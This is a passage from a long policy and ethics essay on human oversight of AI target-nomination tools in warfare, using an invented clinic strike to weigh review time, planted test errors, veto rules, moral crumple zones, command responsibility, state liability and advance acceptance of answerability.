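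The limit on autonomous weapons wouldn't have protected the clinic, because people approved the target. The loss of a supplier's veto matters more. A supplier that learned its customer allowed 60 seconds for each check might want to insist on more time, and its best means would be to threaten to withdraw the tool. If it gives up that power when it signs the contract, it has to ask before selling how the force will use the tool. The government's position has a democratic justification, since voters can't remove a company's directors, but that argument also leaves the government with more of the responsibility for how people use the tool.

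Congress has so far concentrated on autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers of the directive, which also covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. A bill for the next fiscal year may go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust limits into the bill.

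States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2025 the experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with that work. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal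 consensus*, also reports that the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

A treaty on these lines would probably not have covered the clinic's tool anyway. The table shows how far each rule reaches.

| Rule | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only where the software is part of a weapon system |
| The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | Yes, but they ask only for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
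| Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act | No |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Possibly, if it becomes law |
| UN experts' draft | No |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, whatever tools the attacker uses |

The last row gives the most protection. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This duty applied to every person who could have checked the clinic, but it doesn't specify how long a check should take. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine is updated. For now, much depends on whoever designs the screen and draws up the roster.

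### Time and volume

The simplest remedy is to give the analyst more time. In the invented example, the analyst catches five of ten errors with one minute per site and eight with two minutes. Suppose ten minutes would catch nine.

| Time per site | Time for 200 sites | Sites in an eight-hour shift | Wrong strikes if the force checks all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | 480 | 5 |
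| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 240 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 48 | 1 |

Spending a second minute on each site prevents three wrong strikes a day and takes three hours and twenty minutes in total, which an analyst with no other duties could fit into a single shift. Spending another eight minutes on each site prevents only one more wrong strike a day and takes nearly 27 more hours. A force short of analysts might therefore spend ten minutes on each of the 40 sites nearest to housing and two on each of the other 160, which would take 12 hours.

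These catch rates are assumptions, and a force would have to measure its own. People usually make more mistakes when they have to judge quickly, but extra time helps only if they have more evidence to check. Ten minutes is useful to an analyst who can open yesterday's images and a map of medical sites, and much less useful to one who has only a single photograph of a roof. The case for more time rests almost entirely on accuracy, since the Belgian experiments found that time pressure barely changed how responsible people felt.

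A single analyst who spends ten minutes on each site can review at most 48 sites a day. On average, 2.4 of these would be errors, and the analyst would mistakenly approve one about every four days. The other 152 nominations would wait, and about 144 of them would be genuine weapons stores. This delay is a serious problem if the enemy is about to use the weapons. It is less serious if the commander can put the most dangerous sites first, because the sites left waiting are then the least important.

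No experiment has tested a cap on strikes. The best argument for one comes from Gaza, where B. described superiors demanding more targets and officers lowering the threshold to supply them. Under a cap, rejecting a site makes room for a better one instead of creating a problem for the analyst, as it does under a quota. But the force must also keep the tool's threshold fixed, or the extra nominations will pile up and become an argument for lifting the cap.

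### How the approver decides

A commander who approves 195 sites in ten lists can't think about each building. Two minutes on every site would take six and a half hours, leaving little time for other duties. With the cap, about 46 sites would reach the commander, and reviewing them at the same pace would take about an hour and a half. A force that won't accept a cap would need more officers with the authority to approve strikes.

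Requiring a commander to approve each target separately doesn't guarantee that they consider each one. Clicking "approve" 195 times in ten minutes is no better than approving ten lists. Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions also requires a response to each warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues' review of studies of such software, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but the habit is dangerous when a relevant one appears.

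The force could also make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach and two others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their online experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a force that asks its staff which screen they prefer may choose a less effective one.

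Having people record an answer before they see the AI's has another drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In targeting, needless disagreement does less harm than needless agreement as long as the building can be struck another day, but the force should still send disputed files to a second person automatically.

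This measure is harder to apply to a tool that nominates targets, because analysts know that the tool nominated every building they are sent. The force could hide the label, ask "What is this building?" and mix in buildings that the tool never nominated. If a quarter of the files were ordinary buildings, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each file would get through 36 nominations in a shift instead of 48. But the analyst would have to recognise a weapons store, not just fail to rule one out.

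Next, the approver could write a reason in their own words. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. The approver should therefore know from the start that a random sample of the reasons will be read by an independent officer, not by a superior who plainly wants more strikes.

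Writing a reason for each of 195 sites, at a minute each, adds three and a quarter hours, and tired people will paste the same sentence every time, such as "Pattern consistent with weapons storage," which would fit any file. Someone can check a reason that fits only one file, such as "Men unloaded long crates on Tuesday night, and no one has slept there since June." A simple test is to swap the reasons between two files and see whether anyone notices. The force must also stop the software from drafting the reasons. Some officers will write less frankly if they expect a prosecutor to read their words, but an investigator can still learn more from a guarded sentence than from a click.

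### Seeing people and being able to refuse

Another proposal is to show approvers the people a strike might kill. A study Yehonatan Turner presented in 2008 is weak evidence that seeing a face makes people more careful. Radiologists read scans displayed beside a photograph of the patient. Three months later, they saw 81 of the scans again without the photographs, and failed to report about 80 percent of the unexpected findings they had reported before. But Turner's team had picked those 81 scans because the radiologists had found something the first time, and a second reading of scans chosen this way would probably turn up less even if the photographs had no effect.

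Showing analysts the people at a site is more clearly useful as a source of information. An hour of film from the clinic's street might have shown mothers queuing with children at eight in the morning, a strong sign that the building was not a weapons store. Analysts could use that evidence whether or not it upset them. A single picture of the roof with "estimated occupants: 14" underneath gives them a reason to worry but no way to discover the mistake. Filming takes drone hours that soldiers elsewhere may need, and watching people before helping to kill them can harm analysts, as drone crews have found. A force could limit both problems by filming only sites near homes and letting analysts rotate out of the work.

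These measures help only if the reviewer can refuse a strike. When each of several reviewers can block a strike, fewer errors get through than under a majority vote, provided the reviewers don't all make the same mistake. The force can make shared mistakes less likely by giving them different evidence, such as recent images for one, intercepted calls for another and records of schools and hospitals for the third. However, three reviewers with vetoes require three times the staff of a single reviewer and block more genuine targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine sites, a single reviewer blocks nine or ten of the 190 weapons stores, while three with vetoes block about 27.

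A veto also has to take the site off the list. In 2019 an analyst flagged the change at Minab, but nobody who drew up the 2026 strikes saw the note. A blocked site should stay blocked until someone answers the objection in writing. Officers also have to be able to refuse without being punished. If the last officer to refuse a list lost their post, officers can't really use the veto their manual gives them. A force can check for this problem by counting refusals. If the tool is wrong about one site in 20 and three reviewers have blocked nothing in a month, they are holding back for some reason other than the targets being sound.

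### Planting 20 errors

A force can't choose sensibly between these measures if it doesn't know how many errors its reviewers miss. Missed errors are hard to count because often nobody inspects the rubble. Airport security gets around this problem with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags, so managers can see how many each screener catches.

Suppose the force adds 20 false nominations to the day's 200. It chooses buildings that it knows aren't military targets and prepares files that look like the tool's. The analyst knows that the force does this but not when, or which files are false. Suppose the analyst rejects ten of the 20, a catch rate of 50 percent. The analyst also rejected some of the tool's real nominations, and a later check confirms that five of those really were errors. The force can then estimate how many errors got through:

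errors missed = errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate = 5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5

The force has found its five wrong strikes a day without waiting for anyone to dig through the ruins.

One day of testing gives only a rough estimate. If the analyst catches ten of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent, and the number of missed errors from about two to about 14. If the analyst catches 50 of 100 over five days, the likely range narrows to 40 to 60 percent, or roughly three to eight missed errors a day. At a minute for each file, the test takes 20 minutes of the analyst's time each day.

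Planting errors will probably make the analyst look better than they are, because it raises the share of wrong sites from 5 percent to nearly 14 percent, and people find things more easily when there are more of them to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. This also means that planted errors may keep reviewers more alert for as long as the force goes on planting them. The planted files also need to be as misleading as the clinic's was, because the analyst will catch every one that shows a car park or swimming pool and learn nothing from it.

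The obvious danger is that someone bombs a planted site. To prevent this, the force should give the planted files coordinates that no weapon will accept, and automatically remove the files before any list reaches the crew. It should check that these safeguards work before using the files to test analysts.

The force can test the commander the same way, by planting 20 errors directly in the lists without sending them through the analyst. If the commander removes none of them, the true catch rate is very likely below 14 percent, and the second approval adds little except a name on the record. The result is better evidence of whether the commander weighs the sites than any feelings the commander reports.

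### The moral crumple zone

A human approver's name on the record can shield an automated system from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when such a system fails, the nearest human often absorbs the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

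This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap. Families may have somebody to blame, but that person deserves little or none of the blame. Adding a human approver can therefore make a chain less just. If the force had let the tool send its 200 sites straight to the crews, everyone would have asked who allowed that after the clinic was hit. With an analyst in the chain, the force can say that a trained professional checked the site and passed it. People who read only the headline won't learn that the analyst had 60 seconds to do it.

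Official language makes this easier. Under the AI principles that the Department of Defense repeats in its directive, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The principles don't divide that responsibility between an analyst and the officer who set the analyst's pace. A commander with time and good information should answer for an approval. But the analyst's share depends on what the job allowed the analyst to do, and the public is unlikely to take that into account. In the hospital experiment described earlier, participants blamed the nurse no less when the hospital had set the AI up badly.

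Planted errors also offer some protection here. If several competent analysts catch only about half of them at a minute per case, a competent analyst could be expected to miss the clinic at that pace, and the pace is to blame. If the others catch 16 of 20 and this analyst catches ten, some of the blame is the analyst's. The force should record these results before anything goes wrong, and somebody outside the chain should hold them, because after a strike like this one the officer who set the pace has a strong interest in making them disappear.

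Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" doesn't excuse everyone involved. A commander who could have refused the list but didn't read it had plenty of control. People can misuse the phrase, just as they misuse "human in the loop", by applying it to a job title without looking at what the person could do.

### Schwarz's objection

Elke Schwarz would probably find this list of measures worrying. In her 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, she traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin *re* and *spondere*, to pledge in return. Being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect, and regarding them as human beings and not as data points. She thinks the military debate has replaced this relation with lists of requirements that a system must meet, at the risk of "hollowing out what it means to think ethically". She asks whether current choices are leading to a more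 violent future, while others ask how to make instruments of violence comply with the law. Filler similarly complains that militaries mistake being able to trace who did what for accountability, and following procedure for judgement.

A hypothetical force illustrates their fear. It adopts every measure above, its analysts catch 80 percent of planted errors, and every form contains a reason that fits its file. Its headquarters then bombs 46 buildings a day in a crowded city without anyone there having asked whether it should.

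The best reply is that people can't answer for what they never had a chance to consider. If the father whose daughter died asks why, a commander who saw the clinic as one line in a list has nothing to tell him. Ten minutes with the file and the freedom to refuse wouldn't make the commander think ethically, but without them even a very conscientious officer has little chance to. A written reason also comes close to the pledge Schwarz has in mind, if the officer writes it knowing the families may one day read it.

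At the Pentagon, too little compliance looks like a more obvious problem than too much. The office that took charge of responsible AI there in 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, which covers a report by Congress's watchdog. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds from the same report that weapons projects with AI don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely. Schwarz could answer that unfilled posts are to be expected when "responsible AI" is mainly a label. But that is an objection to using it as a label, and a force that measured its catch rate and cut its strikes in response would be doing something quite different.

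Her question about a more violent future is harder to answer, because none of the measures for analysts and commanders tests whether the number of strikes is right. Good checks on each site can even make a large number look respectable. The force could at least extend the rule about written reasons to the people who set the terms. The officer who chooses the pace would write down, before the day's first nomination, why the war needs that many strikes and how many wrong ones to expect. Whoever sets the limit on civilian deaths would do the same. Those two pages would take less time to write than the analyst now spends on 200 files, and they would cover the decisions that kill the most people.

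## Settling who answers for a strike

An officer can write down why the war needs 200 strikes a day and how many of them will probably be wrong without committing anyone to answer for the mistakes. After a missile hits a clinic, the victims' families will want to know who will explain it to them, who will pay for the wounded and whether anyone can stand trial. A force can settle part of this by having people accept responsibility before the strike. The rest depends on courts, governments and what the force does afterwards.

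### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's argument that a fully autonomous robot leaves nobody to blame. They propose that a senior officer or politician, such as a general or president, sign a "blank check", agreeing as a condition of holding office to take the blame and the punishment for whatever such robots do. In exchange, the signatory gets the prestige of the post. Champagne and Tonkens admit that people simply create this link between the signatory and the killing, as they do when they pick a scapegoat, but they think informed consent makes it fair. They also think the robots should not be deployed if nobody will sign.

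Their model is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what her officers do. Filler also uses a captain, who loses her command after a negligent collision even though she was asleep in her cabin. According to Filler, leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. On that explanation, the captain did something wrong before she went to bed, so the example gives little support to blaming someone just because they agreed to be blamed.

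*A Moral Bind* (Chomanski, 2023) examines a similar proposal, the "moral gambit" that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard put forward in 2022. People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon take the gambit if, knowing that it may do things nobody predicted, they willingly accept moral responsibility for those things too, while hoping that they never happen. Taddeo and Blanchard require that the people deciding understand the system and weigh its risks, and that there be audits and a way to put mistakes right. They would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones people would be gambling with someone else's life.

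Both proposals are about autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens set aside systems that leave people in control, on the grounds that humans can always answer for those. The clinic strike is a reason to doubt this, since people controlled every step and perhaps none of them knew enough to deserve blame. A signature could help here for a reason that doesn't depend on the weapon being autonomous. Suppose the commander takes the post for six months and accepts responsibility for every strike. At five wrong strikes a day, that includes about 900 wrong strikes. The commander's consent is informed only if the force discloses this number first, and a commander who has read it and signed can't later claim not to have known the error rate. Best of all, some commanders would refuse to sign until the analyst got a second minute for each site.

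### Whether consent can create blame

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener raised a dilemma for the blank check in 2022. If the signatory is at fault, we can blame them without any signature, and if they aren't, signing can't make blame fitting, just as people don't become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that it does so mainly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing patients in a clinic.

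Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, reply that the robot would never have run if nobody had vouched for it. The signatory therefore helped make the harm possible, and they think this "indirect fault" is enough when the person has consented. But helping make a harm possible isn't a fault in itself, or we could blame whoever fuelled the aircraft. Their own example of a parent who guarantees a grown child's mortgage also counts against them. The parent has to pay if the child stops paying, but the bank has no reason to blame the parent for the missed payments.

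The parent has taken on an obligation. Kiener (2025) thinks people can take on responsibility in the same way, provided the responsibility is answerability, and calls the ability to do this a normative power. It works like promising. If you promise to help a friend move house, the friend gains a claim on your help, and can insist on it or release you. An officer who takes responsibility for the strike on the clinic gives the families a claim to an explanation, an apology and steps to prevent another such strike. The father whose daughter died might get an explanation anyway from a kind press officer, but he would now be entitled to one from the officer who took responsibility.

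Kiener restricts this power to people who had some part in developing or using the system, since an apology from a stranger could be insulting. These people can use it before or after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens reject using it afterward and call people who do so martyrs. They say a Hollywood celebrity can't ask to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. That is a good argument against punishing volunteers, but it doesn't show that an analyst with a perfect excuse shouldn't volunteer to answer the father's questions.

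The two kinds of responsibility also differ in how much a force can demand. Champagne and Tonkens want the signatory to be willing, not "voluntold", their word for someone whom others have volunteered. If refusing to sign ends an officer's career, many signatories will be voluntold. That would be a serious injustice if they faced prison for things they couldn't have foreseen, but it matters much less if they face only a duty to explain. Kiener therefore thinks an organisation may make answerability a condition of taking a post, and a force should adopt this version. It would also solve a practical problem. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In the clinic's chain, at least five people could explain part of what happened, and each could send the father on to the next.

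### Chomanski's objection

Accepting responsibility is worth little if the organisation won't hold anyone to it. Chomanski's main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack on its troops. In September it admitted the strike was a tragic mistake, and in December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted two senior commanders' advice to punish nobody.

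That decision doesn't prove that the system failed, because perhaps nobody deserved punishment. Chomanski's case is stronger on who decides. He quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts of their actions. Commanders then chose whether a case went to trial, even if an inquiry might have embarrassed them. In a force like that, a commander could agree in advance to answer for any strike with little risk of punishment.

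Chomanski also considers what would happen if a military did enforce these promises. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when reviews took two and a half years on average. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because the quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander who can go to prison for wrongly approving a strike, but faces no penalty for wrongly refusing one, has the same incentive to refuse. Such a commander may reject every target near a house, including real weapons stores whose rockets then kill someone else. Filler makes a related point about whole forces, arguing that a commander who avoids AI that would have spared civilians has also chosen a harm and must answer for it.

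A duty to explain creates less of this pressure than a threat of prison, but it also deters less. The force can reduce the imbalance by making commanders explain refusals as well as approvals. The more likely failure is that signing becomes a formality, one of 30 forms an officer signs on the first day. To check, someone could ask the signatories a month later what the tool's error rate is.

### Command responsibility

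Lawyers already have a doctrine for blaming people above the one who did the killing. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew of or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The Cove expects Australian commanders to exercise it for target recommendations from AI that they didn't build. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known version. As Public.Law's *Rome Statute* sets it out, a prosecutor must show that:

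1. the commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces;
2. those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
3. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to;
4. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities;
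5. the crime happened as a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes that lawyers have doubted whether the doctrine requires the superior's failure to have caused the crimes, but that the words "as a result" settle this for the International Criminal Court. Civilian superiors face a more lenient test of knowledge than military commanders. They must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to the text in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. A general is therefore easier to convict than a supplier's manager if neither asked about the tool's test results.

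The case against the commander in the clinic strike fails at the second element, which requires a crime by a subordinate. The analyst and the crew believed they were attacking a weapons store, so they didn't intentionally attack civilians. The other elements fit badly too. A commander who knows the tool's error rate can expect mistakes, but the article is about crimes. And a commander can't refer a tool for prosecution, only switch it off or have engineers test it again.

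Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then count as its commanders, along with the officers in charge. This might satisfy the first element, at least for people who actually control the tool, but not the second. Software has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime that requires intent unless judges drop that requirement. Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, which treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", is more promising. It would cover people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely, such as an officer who had read the test results and still allowed only 60 seconds. But hurrying any attack makes an unlawful outcome more likely, so judges would have to decide how much extra risk is criminal.

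Oimann and Salatino (2025) ask whether the doctrine fits how people think about machines and command. Some evidence suggests it does. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their PackBot robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned them when they were destroyed. In one experiment, people giving orders rated themselves more responsible when a robot carried them out than when a human did. But experiments on obedience suggest that commanders can also have a weak sense of agency, so the law could blame someone who hardly felt that they had acted. Oimann and Salatino don't think this rules the doctrine out, because we already hold commanders responsible for human subordinates despite the same weakness. They do warn against ethical solutions that stray too far from the psychological facts. Someone arranging a chain can't rely on legal liability to make a commander feel responsible.

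Prosecutors have found Article 28 hard to use even when the subordinates are human. The court first convicted someone under it in 2016, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. Appeal judges overturned the conviction two years later, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly assessed what a commander so far from his troops could have done. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, though it can try crimes committed on its members' territory.

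Kevin Jon Heller would say that this problem is not unique to machines, since a soldier who kills civilians by mistake commits no crime either. In his view, an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. That comparison does not help the father, even if he would have had no defendant in an earlier war either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* replies that nobody has to accept the existing gap as inevitable.

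### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through conduct that counts as its own. This includes what soldiers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders, and whether or not they use software. A state responsible for a breach owes full reparation, which can include rebuilding what it destroyed, compensation, and what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

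In the clinic case, the legal issue would be whether the force did everything feasible to verify its targets. Spending a second minute on each site was feasible and would have prevented most of the day's wrong strikes. A court could therefore find a breach without deciding whether to blame the analyst, the commander or the officer who set the pace. The father would have difficulty finding a court to hear his claim, because governments mostly bring such claims against each other, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that states keep their immunity in foreign courts even for grave violations by their armed forces. His government may take up his claim or waive it in a peace settlement.

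A careful force might also owe him nothing. Even with ten minutes for each site, about one wrong strike a day would remain, and a court might well decide that nobody could feasibly have prevented the deaths it caused. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" for cases like these. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order payment without convicting anyone of a crime. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual had criminal intent. In a 2022 article with the same title, she proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

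Liability without fault is much easier to defend for a state than for an officer, because the state only has to pay money, while an officer could go to prison or lose their reputation. It could also give forces a financial reason to check sites for longer. For part of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American rules normally capped a condolence payment at $2,500 for a death. Suppose a force pays that much and its wrong strikes kill four civilians on average, so each wrong strike costs it $10,000. Giving the analyst a second minute for each site, which prevents three wrong strikes a day, would then save $30,000 a day and cost $200 for the extra three hours and twenty minutes of work at $60 an hour.

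Even a very low price on each wrong strike would therefore justify the second minute, but only if the force pays for all of them. If it discovers just one in 200, the expected saving falls to $150 a day, which is less than the extra minute costs. The money must also come from a budget that matters to whoever sets the pace. The force could use planted errors to estimate how many wrong strikes it makes, and pay into a fund based on that estimate before anyone has identified the victims.

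Paying for a harm can also make people feel free to continue it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. Killing civilians is a very different matter, but a small fixed payment may still lead officers at a headquarters to think they have made amends for the clinic when they haven't yet changed the 60 seconds.

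### What investigation and amends can do

A criminal court needs a defendant, and it can convict only if someone was at fault. Investigators can begin without a defendant or known fault, and even if they clear everybody, they can tell the father which building the force thought it was attacking and why. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon's admission also withdrew the claim that the dead had been part of a planned attack, more directly than any prison sentence could have.

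Investigators may also learn more when they aren't looking for someone to punish. Under the international rules for air accidents, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. An analyst who expects a prosecution will get a lawyer and say very little. The same analyst might tell a safety investigator that everyone on the shift had stopped looking at the neighbouring houses. The force could run two inquiries, as air forces do after crashes, and keep what people tell the safety inquiry away from prosecutors. The father may then learn exactly what went wrong but never find out who did it. The force could reduce that risk by giving both inquiries the logs and images and protecting only the interviews.

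Payments can reach families before a court decides who is liable, which matters because the wounded may need surgery years before a ruling. But the United States makes its condolence payments *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting liability, and this can make them look like an attempt to buy silence. The payments are also unreliable. Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

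In August 2022, after the Kabul strike and newspaper investigations of other civilian deaths, Austin announced the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It provided for specialists to advise commanders on risks to civilians before attacks, standard ways to investigate harm, and better procedures for acknowledging it and helping survivors. Congress passed a law requiring the plan's main centre that December, and a departmental instruction followed in 2023. In March 2025, newspapers reported that the Pentagon, by then under Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the centre and the office that ran the policy. Despite the law, the department went on to cut its civilian-protection staff, and officials later listed staff cuts among the causes of the Minab strike.

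### Filler's case for personal ownership

Filler's chapter, published in May 2026, argues that the main danger is that commanders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation", a layer of scores and checks that lets them experience a killing as technically authorised rather than as their own act. Filler holds that responsibility follows authority. Developers answer for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for how they use the system, and states for the rules, but the commander who authorises the system's use keeps the ultimate responsibility and must accept it personally.

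Filler sets a standard of competence under which a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable hasn't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. This is a good test, and a force could apply it before handing over a list. The clinic's commander would fail if they couldn't say how many errors get past the analyst. Filler also wants institutions to slow themselves down through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do, because at high speed there may be no time for anyone to intervene at the end.

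The chapter is less convincing when it attributes every accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Such choices are often the cause, as with the unrevised 60-second limit. But a commander can meet Filler's standard, slow the process down and still hit a clinic that looked like a weapons store from every angle. The commander can own that strike, by explaining it and feeling its weight, without deserving punishment for it. Filler also claims that guilt and hesitation restrain violence, but the case for owning decisions doesn't depend on this, because a commander who has to explain a strike to the families will have to know something about it.

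### The clinic strike under each arrangement

The table applies to the original case, in which everyone followed procedure and nobody in the chain meant to harm civilians. The last column is guesswork, because no study has compared these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who explains | Who pays | Who may be punished | Who is likely to feel the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | The signatory | Nobody, unless the agreement provides for it | The signatory, even without fault | The signatory, unless signing was a ritual |
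| Moral gambit (which Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid for lethal weapons) | Everyone who accepted it | The force, through its process for putting mistakes right | Unclear, since they leave legal responsibility aside | Those who accepted it, if they understood the risk |
| Answerability as a condition of the post | The commander and the officer who set the pace | Nobody automatically | Only someone at fault | Probably both, if they expect to face the families |
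| Command responsibility | Nobody, since no case would reach trial | Nobody | Nobody, without a subordinate's crime | Nobody in particular |
| State responsibility | The government | The state, if the checks fell short of its duty | No individual | Probably nobody |
| War torts (2022 version) | The government, as far as the claim requires | The state, even if the strike was lawful | No individual | Probably nobody |
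| Investigation and amends | The investigators, then the force | The force, if it chooses to | Only someone whose fault a separate inquiry proves | Anyone in the chain who learns what happened |
| Filler's personal ownership | The commander | Nobody automatically | Only someone at fault | The commander, if the training works |

The arrangements that pay families most reliably are the least likely to make anyone feel the burden, and those that single out a person pay families nothing, so a force needs at least one of each. It also has to keep the person it names from becoming a scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens ask for someone of high standing to sign. If the force gives the form to a captain instead, it turns the captain into a moral crumple zone, with the captain's consent. They consider a cynic's objection that once one signatory has gone to prison, another will step up and the killing will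 resume, but they expect volunteers to become scarce after a few disasters. That seems optimistic for an army where promotion depends on taking the post.

In a workable combination, the commander and the officer who sets the pace would read the error rate and the expected number of wrong strikes, then accept a duty to explain. An office outside the chain of command would hold money for survivors and pay it without asking them to drop their claims. Investigators who don't report to either officer would establish the facts, and prosecutors would act only on evidence of fault. Any finding that the force hit a wrong site would also trigger a review of how long each check should take, so replacing one officer couldn't end the matter.

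Officers should still have to explain a strike after they change posts. More than nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still hasn't published its report, and a commander on a six-month tour would have left before the families heard anything. Some officers can't safely meet people from a country they have bombed. A general could go instead, but only after questioning the officer and reading the whole file. The general would also need the authority to answer when a father asks why his daughter's clinic was on the target list.
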